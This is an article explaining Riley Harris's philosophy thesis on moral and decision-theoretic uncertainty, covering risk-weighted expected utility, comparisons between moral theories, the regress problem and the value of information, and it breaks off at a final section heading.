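# Riley Harris's research on decision theory, moral uncertainty and AI risk

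## Riley Harris's research and the ideas it rests on

Riley Harris is a philosopher who works on normative uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which norms should govern a choice. The uncertainty may be moral, such as how much a person owes to strangers, or it may concern risk, such as whether a small chance of a great benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain. Harris's main work is a Master of Philosophy thesis at the University of Adelaide, dated October 2021. Two papers in progress are about the dangers of artificial intelligence.

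### Career and writings

Harris took a bachelor's degree in economics at Adelaide as well as the research master's in philosophy, and the thesis draws heavily on both fields. Harris worked on it from February 2019 to October 2021, supervised by Antony Eagle and Garrett Cullity. Scholarships from the Australian government and the university supported the work, along with grants from the Australasian Association of Philosophy, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the Centre on Long-Term Risk, a research group.

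By July 2022 Harris was also supporting research at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, where philosophers, economists and psychologists worked on questions that matter to people trying to do the most good. This comes from the biography accompanying Harris's author's note on *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, written for Effective Thesis, an organisation that advises students on research topics. The institute's publication list includes several works that Harris's thesis discusses, including the 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty* by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, but no paper by Harris. The institute closed at the end of July 2025, so Harris can no longer hold a role there.

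The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, lists Harris's affiliation as Oxford University in an undated profile, *Riley Harris*, without giving a post or department. The Global Priorities Institute was part of Oxford, so both entries may describe the same job. The latest dated source on Harris is a September 2023 forum post, *Announcing Million Year View*, in which the user rileyharris introduced a blog. Web searches for Harris's name found no current position or later paper.

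| Work | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (thesis of three essays) | October 2021 | Open access through the university |
| "Information Value & Decision Theoretic Hierarchies" (first essay) | 2021 | Unpublished and unsubmitted at the time of the thesis |
| "Weak Comparability" (second essay) | 2021 | Unpublished and unsubmitted at the time of the thesis |
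| "When Forced, Do Your Best" (third essay) | 2021 | Part of the thesis |
| "Defending Trade-Off Approaches to Moral Uncertainty" | Undated; in the thesis bibliography | Unpublished |
| "Ethical Pluralism as a Practical Solution to Moral Uncertainty" | Undated; in the thesis bibliography | Unpublished |
| A short paper on comparing decision theories | By 2022 | Shared online |
| "Existential risk from artificial intelligence in the absence of a singularity" | Undated | In progress; abstract on the Future of Life Institute profile |
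| "Safe or useful? An impossibility theorem for AI safety" | Undated | In progress; abstract on the Future of Life Institute profile |

Harris answers a different question in each of the three essays in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value* (2021): when it is worth learning how to decide, how far the claims of rival moral theories can be compared, and how anyone can decide if every rule for handling uncertainty is itself open to doubt.

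Web searches turn up no published replies to Harris's thesis and no citations of it, though a citation index might list some. PhilArchive, an online philosophy repository, shows 105 downloads of the thesis, including clicks on external links. It shows the same number for the preceding six months, which suggests that the count dates from soon after the upload. Several specialists commented on the thesis while Harris was writing it, including Bykvist, the philosophers Katie Steele and Hayden Wilkinson, and the economist Philip Trammell, whose model Harris extends.

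In assessing this work, Harris thought the review of the literature on comparing moral theories made its case clearly, and considered the claim that the verdicts of different decision theories are comparable important and original. Harris was "pretty pessimistic" about the results on information value, thinking that someone could probably devise a better framework and that even a sound version would need more work before it helped anyone with a real decision. Harris also doubted whether the new argument in the second essay and the solution in the third would hold up when worked out in full. These doubts are weak evidence against the arguments, since authors can be modest, but they do indicate which parts to examine most closely.

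### Three kinds of uncertainty

Harris opens the thesis with the example of buying a flat white in a café in Adelaide. The money could have helped someone in need, and although Harris already gave away a percentage of a student stipend, Harris could clearly have given more. Whether buying the coffee was right depends on how far people must sacrifice their personal projects to do what is best for everyone, and Harris had to decide without knowing the answer.

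Suppose Harris had chosen to donate. The money could go directly to one of the world's poorest people or fund research that might lower the chance of a pandemic that kills millions. This choice raises three different doubts.

- Empirical uncertainty is doubt about the facts. The donor does not know what the recipient will do with the cash or whether the research will succeed.
- Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral theory is true, and so about how valuable the outcomes are. The donor may not know how to weigh the needs of people alive now against those of people not yet born. Harris's introduction uses the term "value uncertainty" for this.
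- Decision-theoretic uncertainty is doubt about which rule for weighing risky options is right. Leaving the house each morning seems an acceptable risk and driving drunk does not, but many cases lie between. Harris's introduction has "risk uncertainty" here.

The third kind can remain even when the facts and the values are clear. A donor might know that the research has exactly one chance in a thousand of preventing a pandemic, and know exactly how much each life counts. The cash gift will certainly do some good, while the research will almost certainly do none but might do an enormous amount. The donor still has to decide whether such a long shot is worth taking, and neither more data nor a better theory of what is valuable will settle that.

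Harris concedes that the distinction might not be fundamental, and that all three doubts may reduce to empirical uncertainty. Harris replies that biology may likewise reduce to physics, but advances in biology are still useful. This seems enough to justify using the distinction, since a field trial can measure how a cash gift affects a household's income but can't show how much future people matter.

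Scholars have divided their attention very unevenly. Work on choice under empirical uncertainty goes back to the eighteenth century. A few Catholic theologians took up moral uncertainty early on, but philosophers largely ignored it until the last quarter of the twentieth century. It now has a place in standard reference works: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* raises the question of what to do when "uncertain about the relevant moral principles themselves". On decision-theoretic uncertainty Harris knew of only a few papers in 2021, and only Trammell's dealt with the kind at issue in the thesis. (Philosophers also use "decision theory" for a dispute over whether to judge an act by what it causes or by what it is evidence for. Harris leaves that dispute aside.)

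### What a gamble is worth

As Harris uses the term, a decision theory assigns an option a single number based on the values and probabilities of its possible outcomes. According to the theory, this number is the option's subjective choiceworthiness, or how strong the reasons are for choosing it given what the chooser believes. The option's objective choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons are given the facts, which the chooser may not know.

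A single gamble, an even chance of 100 or 0, is enough to distinguish the main theories. The numbers measure value rather than money, so they already account for a second hundred dollars mattering less than the first. The gamble is not Harris's own, but the figures follow from the definitions in the thesis.

Expected Utility, the orthodox theory, values an option at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, so a gamble with equal chances of 100 and 0 is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50. Maximin values an option at its worst possible outcome, so the gamble is worth 0 and a chooser should prefer a guaranteed 1. Maximax values an option at its best possible outcome, so the gamble is worth 100 and a chooser should prefer it to a guaranteed 99. Few people would endorse Maximin or Maximax, but they mark the ends of a range of attitudes to risk, with Expected Utility as the neutral point between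 them.

The philosopher Lara Buchak defended the territory in between in a 2013 book, *Risk and Rationality*, building on work by the economists John Quiggin and Menahem Yaari. In Buchak's theory, Risk-Weighted Expected Utility, the chooser first lines up the outcomes from worst to best, u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The worst outcome counts in full, because the chooser is sure of getting at least that much. Each step up from there counts as a possible gain, multiplied by a weight that depends on the probability of getting at least that far:

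value = u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

Here p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of doing at least as well as u₂ and u₃, respectively. The function r turns a probability into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p², an even chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.25, and the 100-or-0 gamble is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to Expected Utility. It becomes Maximin if r(p) = 0 for every p below 1, and Maximax if r(p) = 1 for every p above 0.

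Harris uses a case adapted from Buchak to show why someone might depart from the average. A god offers Gjorn free coffee. In the first version, the god flips a coin twice. Heads on the first flip wins a coffee on Tuesday, and tails on the second wins one on Wednesday. In the second version, which costs a few cents, a single flip decides between Tuesday and Wednesday, so Gjorn is sure to get exactly one coffee. Both versions offer one coffee on average, so under Expected Utility the few cents are wasted. Gjorn pays them anyway, and many people would find that reasonable. Risk-Weighted Expected Utility can accommodate the choice. If each coffee is worth 1 and r(p) = p², the two-flip version is worth r(0.75) + r(0.25) = 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625, while the sure coffee is worth 1, minus the few cents.

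The example depends on Harris's stipulation that the two coffees are equally and independently valuable. If a week without coffee would be especially bad for Gjorn, then the first coffee is worth more than the second, and paying can be rational under Expected Utility too. To accept the case as evidence for Buchak, one has to believe that the preference for certainty would remain after all such differences in value were accounted for.

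Harris thinks that even Buchak's theory may not be flexible enough, because a person's attitude to risk should be able to vary with the stakes. In another of Harris's cases, Colel pays $15 for a ticket with some chance of winning $1 million, and Eloy, who sells it, would have to give up the family home and everything else to pay out. Harris finds it reasonable for the same person to buy such a ticket and refuse to sell one, even if both sides of the bet have the same expected utility. Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Williamson (a younger philosopher than the well-known Oxford logician of that name) had a theory in draft that allows for this, Weighted Linear Utility. It weights outcomes instead of probabilities. With an illustrative weighting of theirs, 1 divided by (1 + √u), the 100-or-0 gamble is worth about 8.3, a twelfth of the top prize. If the prize is only 1, the gamble is worth a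 third of it. With Buchak's formula and r(p) = p², the gamble is worth a quarter of the prize in both cases.

Harris also disagrees with Buchak in holding that a single weighting function is best, and the rest of the thesis relies on this claim. Buchak thinks many different weighting functions are rational, much as many different tastes are. For Harris, calling a choice irrational means only that it is not among the best available, which can be a very mild criticism. Without some such assumption, it is less clear what decision-theoretic uncertainty is uncertainty about. Someone who has settled on r(p) = p², and who accepts that a neighbour with r(p) = p reasons equally well, has no fact left to discover about which of them is right. They could still wonder which weightings are permissible, but that is a narrower question than the one Harris sets out to answer.

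### Why it matters for setting priorities

These differences also affect public spending decisions. Suppose a government can either guarantee a benefit of 40 for people alive now or fund a programme that has a 50% chance of bringing future people a benefit of 100 and otherwise achieves nothing. Under Expected Utility, the programme is worth 50, so it is the better choice. With r(p) = p², it is worth only 25, so the guaranteed benefit is better.

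An official who is neutral about risk but counts benefits to future people at half their size also values the gamble at 25, since it is then an even chance of 50 or 0. The two officials agree only by coincidence. If the future benefit were certain, the risk-averse official would value it at the full 100, while the official who discounts the future would still value it at 50. Better decision theory would correct a mistake by the risk-averse official, whereas a mistake by the other would call for better ethics.

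Harris points out that societies already pay philosophers, economists and mathematicians to spend part of their time studying how people should make decisions, and that it is natural to wonder whether the public gets a good deal. People usually value research by how much it improves later choices. But nobody knows the findings in advance, so research is a gamble, and its value depends on which risks are worth taking. When the research is about which risks are worth taking, the funder needs a way to value it before knowing the answer.

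In the author's note, Harris admits that the direct usefulness of any single piece of theory is often hard to see. Harris instead defends the field as a whole, citing the influence of early utilitarians on the British Empire's abolition of slavery and of the philosopher Peter Singer on the animal rights movement, though Harris had not examined either history closely enough to be sure that it holds up. Harris also gives a reason to expect the stakes to grow. People may one day hand most of their decisions to autonomous systems, and the values and rules built into those systems would then matter far more than any one person's choice about a coffee.

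## Two objections to deciding under moral uncertainty

Expected Utility and its rivals are rules for weighing outcomes whose values the chooser already knows. Someone unsure which moral theory is true might hope to weigh each theory's recommendations similarly, by how likely the theory is to be true. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Moral uncertainty* lists two important problems with this: there may be no principled way to compare value between moral theories, and any method for handling moral uncertainty is itself open to doubt. Harris addresses the comparison problem in "Weak Comparability" and the regress of doubts in "When Forced, Do Your Best".

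### Jill and the Medicine

Harris borrows the central example from MacAskill and Ord. Jill is a doctor with one vial of life-saving medicine and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne but leave her with about half her quality of life, or it would restore Charlotte to full health. Giving each of them half would save both but leave them at slightly less than half of full health. Jill is certain that the patients' welfare should be added together, but she thinks chimpanzee welfare is equally likely to count for nothing or to count as much as human welfare.

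| Option | Value if chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing | Value if it counts equally | Average at even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vial to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the vial | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| Whole vial to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the vial is certain to be slightly wrong, since it falls 1 or 2 short of the best option, but giving the whole vial to either patient risks falling 50 short. Harris's intuition is that Jill should split it. Splitting also has the highest average on these figures, as it would for any credence between about 2% and 96% that chimpanzees count equally.

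My Favourite Theory is the rule of acting on whichever moral theory one finds most probable. Jill could never split under this rule, because neither of her theories ranks splitting first. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible fails for the same reason. Harris concludes that a good method should be "stake-sensitive", meaning it should account for how much is at stake according to each theory as well as how probable the theory is.

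The averages assume, however, that a unit of value is the same size in both columns. Multiplying the second column by 100 would give Charlotte the whole vial, and dividing it by 100 would give it to Anne. Neither change affects what the second theory recommends to someone who is sure of it, so the theory's rankings aren't enough to determine which scale is right. Harris sketches a proof that, with a free choice of scales, one can make the averaging rule pick any option that at least one theory ranks first.

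### The case against comparison, and Harris's reply

Some philosophers conclude that nobody can make such comparisons. E. J. Gracely called them "essentially meaningless" in 1996. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended a refined version of My Favourite Theory in 2014, found it "hard to see how any intertheoretic comparison of value whatsoever could be made". They can point to cases where the question seems misplaced. Suppose one theory requires stealing because it would bring about the best consequences, while another forbids it as a violation of duty. It is hard to say whether the wrong on the second theory is bigger than the good on the first. They can also argue that each moral theory covers what people should do if it is true, but not how to weigh it against a competitor.

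Harris replies that even if some comparisons between theories fail, others may not. In one example, a diner slightly prefers a beef burger to vegetarian gnocchi, and thinks it equally likely that animals have no moral weight and that they have the same weight as humans. Choosing the gnocchi would mean a little less pleasure, whereas choosing the burger might be as bad as eating a person. Harris finds it obvious that eating the burger, if animals matter as much as humans, would be worse than missing out on a little pleasure if they don't matter. If so, at least one comparison between theories is possible, and Harris thinks we should test theories of comparison against such judgements even before anyone can explain them.

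Another objection is that a theory with very high stakes can determine a choice even when the chooser thinks the theory is improbable. Harris accepts this in moderate cases, since people sensibly insure their homes against unlikely fires. Harris sets aside, as a separate problem, the extreme case in which a theory dominates every decision no matter how improbable it is.

This leads to a distinction between strong and weak comparability. Strong comparability is the claim that, in every possible situation, the chooser knows which of any two reasons is stronger and by exactly how much. Harris accepts only weak comparability, the claim that the chooser sometimes knows which is stronger.

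The weak claim is enough to guide Jill if she gives the two theories equal credence, even though she seemed to need exact numbers. Splitting beats giving everything to Anne if a gain of 48 on the second theory matters more than a loss of 1 on the first. It beats giving everything to Charlotte if a gain of 49 on the first theory matters more than a loss of 2 on the second. Jill needs only those two comparisons, and both hold if the second theory's units are anywhere from a forty-eighth to about 24 times the size of the first's. With lopsided credences she would need more. If she gave the second theory a probability of 10%, for example, she would have to judge that the gain of 48 matters at least nine times as much as the loss of 1. Harris does not work through these thresholds, but they suggest that a stake-sensitive method can often work with rough comparisons.

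Harris leaves open which theories are comparable. The philosopher Christian Tarsney proposes that theories are comparable when they share principles strong enough to supply a common measure, which would partly answer the question. Jill's two theories agree completely about human welfare, so a year of Anne's life can serve as the unit for both. The two theories of stealing have no such measure. Tarsney argues that precise comparisons are often possible within a class of related theories, which is more than weak comparability requires.

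### Rescaling the theories

A more ambitious approach tries to make all theories comparable by stretching or squeezing their scores. MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord develop it in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), where they argue that every theory should be given the same variance (a measure of how widely its scores spread around their average) because this gives each theory an "equal say".

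They make "equal say" precise in two ways. The first measures a theory's influence by how far its scores lie from the nearest flat theory, which is one that gives every option the same score and so has no influence on the choice. The nearest flat theory gives every option the original theory's average score, so if distance is the ordinary geometric kind, equal distance amounts to equal variance. The second requires every theory to have the same expected gain from being included in the decision. Measuring that gain already requires a common scale, and equal variance is the only scale that, when used to measure the gains, is also the scale that makes them equal. Both results apply before the chooser weights the theories by their probabilities.

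Rescaling changes almost nothing in Jill's case, so she still splits the vial. The three scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 23.3 under the first theory and 23.1 under the second.

Harris thinks that this is the best purely statistical method but that it fails in a case called A Change of Mind, adapted from MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. A utilitarian first believes that animals matter much less than humans, and later believes that they matter equally. The utilitarian might, for example, discover that animals have rich experiences of the kind that always seemed valuable in humans, or decide that the supposedly special features of human experience were never valuable. In the first case the world seems to contain more value than before, and in the second less.

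Some invented numbers show why this could matter. Suppose harm to a human originally counted for 100 and the same harm to an animal for 10. The new theory then has a reason of 100 against harming a cow if animals rise to the human level, but only 10 if humans fall to the animal level. Now suppose the diner gives equal credence to a different theory, which has a reason of 20 for eating the burger. The diner should refuse the burger in the first case and eat it in the second. But the new theory's scores in the first case are ten times its scores in the second, so rescaling them to equal variance makes them identical, and the method must give the same advice in both cases.

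Harris generalises this into an impossibility theorem. No statistical rescaling method can satisfy three conditions:

- Determinacy: every option gets an exact value after rescaling.
- Consistency: the method combines theories consistently, by reference to their statistical properties.
- Intuitiveness: the results respect our intuitions about how strong various reasons are.

A statistical method responds only to the pattern of scores, and two theories can have the same pattern even though one seems to contain much more value. The argument is closer to a counterexample with a general lesson than to a theorem, because nobody has defined the intuitiveness condition precisely. A critic can also reject the intuition and say that the "rich" and "poor" versions are one theory written in two units, since they rank every option and every gamble identically. Harris answers that intuitions about cases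 are part of the reason to believe in comparisons at all, so a defender of rescaling cannot easily discard them.

The theorem is also narrower than the thesis introduction suggests. Harris writes there that "no approach" can account for these cases, and treats the result as a refutation of strong comparability. But the argument covers only methods that use only scores. A method that also considered why the utilitarian's mind changed could treat the two cases differently, and the essay leaves to further work whether other accounts do any better. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, recommends equal variance for theories that are not comparable with each other. A Change of Mind gives no reason to reject equal variance as a fallback for such theories, because the theories it involves do seem comparable.

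Gustafsson raises a broader objection in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, arguing that My Favourite Theory can prescribe a sequence of choices that is worse, in expected moral value, according to every theory the chooser gives any credence. Gustafsson finds that the problem extends to variance normalisation and other methods that avoid comparing value between theories. This is a change of view for Gustafsson, who co-authored the 2014 defence, and it helps Harris because it shows that avoiding comparisons has its own problems. Sven Neth also rejects variance normalisation as a way to make utility functions comparable, according to the abstract on Neth's PhilPeople profile for "Variance Normalization and Disagreement", forthcoming in *Erkenntnis*.

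*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), which concerns compromises between agents with different goals, raises the further difficulty that equal variance can leave one party expecting to lose from the deal. That seems a serious fault in a bargain between agents who could walk away, but it is less clearly a fault when one person is weighing moral theories, because a theory has no interests to protect.

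### From persons to theories

Harris begins his own argument for weak comparability by describing what else a sceptic would have to give up. If one person thinks abortion is best avoided, mainly because of its effects on the mother, and another thinks it is as bad as murder, most people would say that the second person thinks abortion is worse. But Harris argues that if value is never comparable between moral theories, strength of preference is not comparable between people either, because a well-behaved moral theory has the same formal structure as a person's preferences. Preference utilitarianism, which tells people to satisfy preferences as far as possible overall, would then be unworkable.

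The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person's identity over time is no deep fact beyond memory, character and the other psychological links that connect a series of selves, much as a shared history connects the citizens of a nation. If so, comparing one's present welfare with one's past welfare resembles comparing the welfare of two people. Harris is confident that a period of peace while writing the thesis was better than earlier periods of depression. Denying this would be implausible, and would also make it meaningless to say that people should do what is best for themselves over their whole lives. Since these comparisons sometimes succeed, Harris infers that comparisons between people and between theories sometimes do too.

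The last step of the argument is the weakest. Two people may have the same formal structure as two theories, but unlike Kantianism and utilitarianism, people also share a biology. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, examines the suggestion that human beings should have similarly structured utility functions because they belong to one species. Schulz finds the argument uncompelling as it stands, but it at least identifies a possible basis for comparing people.

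Harris's examples also measure different things. In *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* (1995), Daniel Hausman distinguished how well satisfied two people's preferences are from how well off the people are. Harris can learn something about being well or badly off by remembering a depression, but a moral theory has only its ranking of options and can't be well or badly off. The abortion example comes closer to what Harris needs, but it works because both people presumably regard murder as a grave wrong, which is the kind of shared principle Tarsney relies on as a common point of reference.

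The argument therefore works best against a sceptic who rejects all comparisons because preference rankings have no common scale. That reasoning would also rule out comparisons between people. A sceptic who thinks that people have something in common that moral theories lack can accept everything Harris says about depression and still refuse to compare utilitarianism with Kantianism.

### The regress problem

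Even if the comparison problem has a solution, Jill could still wonder whether averaging is the right way to use the numbers. Harris illustrates the regress with Ada, who sets environmental policy and doesn't know how heavily to discount benefits to future generations. He gives policy A scores of 30, 20 and 10 under three possible discount rates, and policy B scores of 100, 10 and 1. If Ada finds the rates equally likely, B has the higher average score, 37 against 20, but A is more likely to be the better policy because it scores higher under two of the three rates. To choose between maximising the average and picking the option most likely to be best, Ada needs another rule, about which she may also be unsure, and so on without end.

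Andrew Sepielli wrote that uncertainty "all the way up" makes the whole project "look pointless". Brian Weatherson took the regress as an objection to norms that depend on what a person believes. Harris replies that even if the most important norms don't depend on belief, others may, and the regress would return for those.

A person could easily stop the regress by adopting, at every level, the rule of picking whatever has the worst possible result. That rule would select itself at each level and produce a decision, but a terrible one. Harris wants a way of stopping the regress that is also plausibly rational, and considers two existing proposals.

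Michael Zimmerman's 2008 proposal, in Harris's reading, is that people should reason as far up the levels as they can. Everyone eventually reaches a level they cannot think beyond, and there they should choose the act with the greatest expected value. Harris raises a small difficulty with that last instruction. A person at the limit might be torn between two rules that both counsel caution about risk, and averaging their verdicts without any caution would then seem wrong. Harris suggests following the most plausible rule at that level instead. (Harris also allows that Zimmerman may not have meant that people must always reason to their limit, in which case the two views are close.)

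Trammell (2021) offers a mathematical answer in *Fixed-point solutions to the regress problem in normative uncertainty*. At each level, the rules that a person finds plausible give an act a range of possible values. If the rules at the next level always give values strictly between the extremes, the range shrinks. It might run from 0 to 100, then from 25 to 75, then from 37.5 to 62.5, closing in on 50. The act's value is then 50, even though the person remains unsure at every level.

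A range could go from 0–100 to 20–80 to 30–70 and keep narrowing forever without getting inside 40–60, so Trammell's guarantee needs more than shrinking. According to Harris, it also requires that a person take only finitely many theories seriously at each level, that those theories give complete and continuous numerical verdicts on a common scale, and that whichever theory is true at one level be true at all of them. Harris rejects this last condition, the analogue principle, for reasons discussed with the work on information value.

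Harris's main objection to both proposals is that they are too demanding. In one example, Baxter is on the way to an important presentation, exactly on time, and sees a five-cent coin in the street. Picking it up might take two seconds, a rate of $90 an hour, but it is also a distraction. Harris doesn't know what Baxter should do, but is sure that Baxter should not stop to reason through ever-higher levels of uncertainty. In another example, modelled on one of Singer's, Peter is wearing new $300 shoes and sees a child drowning in a shallow river. The child will die if Peter stops to reason to the limit or calculate a fixed point.

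These cases are awkward for anyone who tells people to reason as far as they can. They are a weaker objection to Trammell, whose result concerns whether an act has a definite value. An act can have a definite value even if the agent never calculates it, just as a bridge can have a safe maximum load that a driver never works out. Harris considers using fixed points to derive rules of thumb for common situations, but objects that people's beliefs often fail to meet the conditions, so the rules would cover only some cases.

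### "When forced, do your best"

Harris's alternative starts with choices that people cannot postpone. If a runaway train is about to hit five people and someone could divert it towards one person, doing nothing is also a choice. Under Harris's rule, anyone forced to choose must take the option that appears best given their current considerations.

The rule applies even to choices that could wait, because thinking further is itself an option. Baxter can take the coin, leave it or deliberate, and must do one of these now. After a minute's thought, Baxter faces the same three options again. Every decision is therefore forced once the list of options is complete. Baxter only has to judge whether another round of thinking looks better than acting, and never has to settle all the higher levels. In a forum summary, *Key points of my thesis*, Harris adds that someone who stops deliberating should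 use their best guess about how to reason at the highest level they have reached.

Thinking further cannot be worth more than the gap between the best and worst options. For Baxter that gap is at most five cents, and being late would be worse than losing five cents. Peter has a great deal at stake but already knows what to do, so deliberation would only delay him. Ada also has a great deal at stake but is unsure what to do, so she should think for a long time. Harris expects the benefit of each further round of thinking to fall eventually, either because the person has resolved most of their doubt or because they realize that they can't.

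One objection is that judging whether to deliberate requires a rule for weighing the benefits and drawbacks, and that rule is as uncertain as any other. Harris answers in a footnote by assuming that people can do their best, starting if necessary from a quick, intuitive judgement. This stops the regress by letting an unexamined judgement stand. A critic might ask why, if that is acceptable, Ada could not have trusted her intuition about the policy at the start. Harris can reply that she could have, if her intuition had been that further thought was not worth it. Harris says that someone who thinks deliberation is always best either is missing something obvious or has very unusual values.

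The answer is more convincing for Baxter than for Ada. On almost any sensible way of weighing Baxter's options, five cents is not worth a long delay. How much Ada stands to gain from further thought depends on how much is at stake, which differs between her moral theories. To judge whether thinking is worthwhile, she has to compare stakes between theories, which is only sometimes possible, according to Harris's second essay. Russell (2021) shows in *The Value of Normative Information* that the principle that learning normative truths is useful for making decisions is inconsistent with the same principle about empirical truths. Harris needs only the weaker claim that deliberation is sometimes worthwhile, but Russell's result shows that we cannot assume deliberation is even useful.

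Harris also acknowledges that someone might doubt the rule "when forced, do your best" itself, which could start another regress. The essay has no answer to this, and Harris says the competing proposals have none either.

A different problem is that Harris's rule doesn't work for a reasoner that can work out everything that follows from its beliefs instantly and without using energy, since it would have no reason to stop deliberating. Harris sets this case aside as physically impossible, because all information processing takes time or energy. If deliberation takes even a little of either, the rule works again, because an agent that deliberated without end would miss every chance to use what it learned, and if thinking used energy, it would eventually burn up the universe. This is a fair reply for practical advice. But philosophers often use idealised reasoners to ask what rationality would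 require without human limits. Harris's rule doesn't answer that question, whereas Trammell's method does whenever its conditions hold.

In the author's note, published the year after the thesis, Harris expresses doubts about both essays. Harris is more specific in *Key points of my thesis*, calling the regress solution "pretty general and vague" and hoping that someone will test a precise version. For comparability, Harris proposes mapping exactly which moral theories are comparable, and in which situations.

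## The value of learning how to decide

"When forced, do your best" tells people to keep thinking only while further thought looks worthwhile, so it needs an account of what learning is worth. Harris offers one in the first essay of the thesis, but that account covers decision-theoretic uncertainty, not moral uncertainty. Moral theories are only sometimes comparable, so learning about them may have no definite value.

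### What a chooser would pay

In Harris's example, Artemis is deciding whether to take a drug. People with gene A but not gene B get a lasting boost in well-being, people with B alone notice nothing, and people with both suffer six months of side effects. A test for both genes would show how the drug will affect Artemis, while a test for B alone might leave some doubt. Artemis is also unsure which of two decision theories to follow, and could take a university class that would leave Artemis 90% sure of one of them. Harris wants a single measure of the value of both the tests and the class.

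In the model, information comes as a signal, which is a set of possible messages, exactly one of which the chooser will receive. Each message rules out some combinations of facts and decision theories. The chooser knows how likely each message is but not which one will come. The value of the signal is the price, ψ, that would leave the chooser indifferent between buying it and going without:

value now of (best option after the message, having paid ψ) = value now of (best option without the message)

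To work out the left side, the chooser first asks how good the best option would look after each message. This gives one value for each message, and the chooser then evaluates the spread of values like any other gamble.

Suppose someone who follows Expected Utility can have either a sure 4 or an even chance of 10 or 0. Without information, the gamble is better because it averages 5. If a message will reveal how the gamble turns out, they will take the 10 after good news and the sure 4 after bad news, for an average of 7. The message is worth 2, assuming that paying for it reduces every outcome equally.

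The term "value now" needs more explanation when the chooser is unsure which decision theory is right. Harris borrows a hierarchy of theories from Trammell, in which second-level theories combine the verdicts of ordinary decision theories into one number, third-level theories combine the verdicts of second-level theories, and so on. Harris compares this to gymnastics, where a judge scoring alone sets the score, while each judge on a panel only proposes one. The option has a definite value if the chooser accepts a single theory at some level, or if only one number lies within the range of verdicts at every level, as in Trammell's fixed-point solution. Harris intends the results about information to hold in both cases.

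### A common scale for decision theories

As with moral theories, averaging the values that different decision theories assign to an option makes sense only if those values are on the same scale. Harris argues that they are, because all plausible decision theories assign the same value to a certain outcome. A sure 50 is worth 50 whatever the right attitude to risk. Each theory also values any gamble the same as some sure amount. The 100-or-0 gamble is worth a sure 50 under Expected Utility and a sure 0 under Maximin. Since these sure amounts are comparable across theories, so are the values assigned to the gamble.

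This also settles which version of a theory to use. Multiplying every expected utility by 99 and adding 7 would leave the ranking of options unchanged, but it would value a sure 50 at 4,957 instead of 50. Harris considers the worry that cautious theories get too little influence because they assign low numbers to gambles, and replies that assigning those low numbers is what makes a theory cautious. Raising the numbers for all gambles would also overvalue sure outcomes.

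The argument is convincing if value has a numerical scale before anyone chooses a decision theory, as Harris assumes. Many decision theorists instead start with a person's choices and construct utilities to fit them. The same person can then have different utilities under Expected Utility and Buchak's theory, and there may be no neutral "sure 50" common to both. The argument also fails for a rule that leaves some gambles unranked, such as one that ranks an option above another only when it does better however things turn out. Harris did not look for a plausible theory that can't be compared with others, and lists this as future work. In the author's note, Harris admits to not really understanding the scepticism about comparing decision theories, and invites a reply.

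### The same theory at every level

Trammell's guarantee of a single value relies on the analogue principle, that the same theory is true at every level. This principle is plausible because the theories all turn a spread of values into one number. It also means that someone who gives Maximax a 2% chance of being the right decision theory must give it the same chance at every higher level.

Harris objects that this counts a small credence over and over. The same thing would happen in a parliament that met infinitely many times to decide how much an option is worth, starting each session from the values it reached in the last. Suppose its members balance each other except for one extremist who favours risk. The extremist can move the result only slightly at each session, but over infinitely many sessions the parliament ends up exactly where the extremist wants it.

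For example, suppose someone facing the 100-or-0 gamble has 98% credence in Expected Utility and 2% in Maximax. At the first level, the gamble is worth 50 under Expected Utility and 100 under Maximax. At the second level, Expected Utility gives the credence-weighted average of those values, which is 51, while Maximax still gives 100. The value under Expected Utility at level k is 100 − 50 × 0.98ᵏ⁻¹, which approaches 100 as k increases.

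| Level | Lower value, with 2% credence in Maximax | Lower value, with 2% credence in a rule 99% of the way from worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 51 | 51 |
| 10 | 58.3 | 57.8 |
| 50 | 81.4 | 75.3 |
| 100 | 93.2 | 81.1 |
| Limit | 100 | 82.7 |

But Trammell's guarantee does not cover Maximax, because it requires theories to "compromise" by staying strictly between the extremes of the level below. Harris mentions this condition in a footnote to the third essay but does not apply it here. Trammell also recognised that uncompromising theories can determine a decision however little credence one gives them.

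The last column of the table therefore replaces Maximax with a rule that compromises slightly, placing the value 99% of the way from the worst verdict to the best. The gamble's value now settles at about 82.7, so a rule with 2% of the chooser's credence still gets two-thirds of the influence. This is less than the total takeover Harris describes. The appendix to the thesis claims to prove that the most extreme theory without a counterweight always takes over completely, but the proof assumes that this theory gives the same value at every level. Maximax does, but the 99% rule starts at 99 and falls to 82.7.

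The problem nearly disappears with milder theories. If the 2% goes to a rule that places the value 60% of the way from worst to best, the gamble ends up at about 50.5. Harris's objection is therefore strongest against people who take nearly uncompromising theories seriously.

A defender of Trammell could say that nothing is counted twice, because each level deals with a new doubt about how to handle the doubts below it. But under the analogue principle, a single fact determines whether Maximax is true at every level or at none, so the chooser has only one 2% doubt. Harris seems to find it suspicious that the chooser treats this doubt as if it arose afresh at each level. Harris concludes that higher-order theories must differ from ordinary ones in some important way, but doesn't say how.

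### When free information is unwelcome

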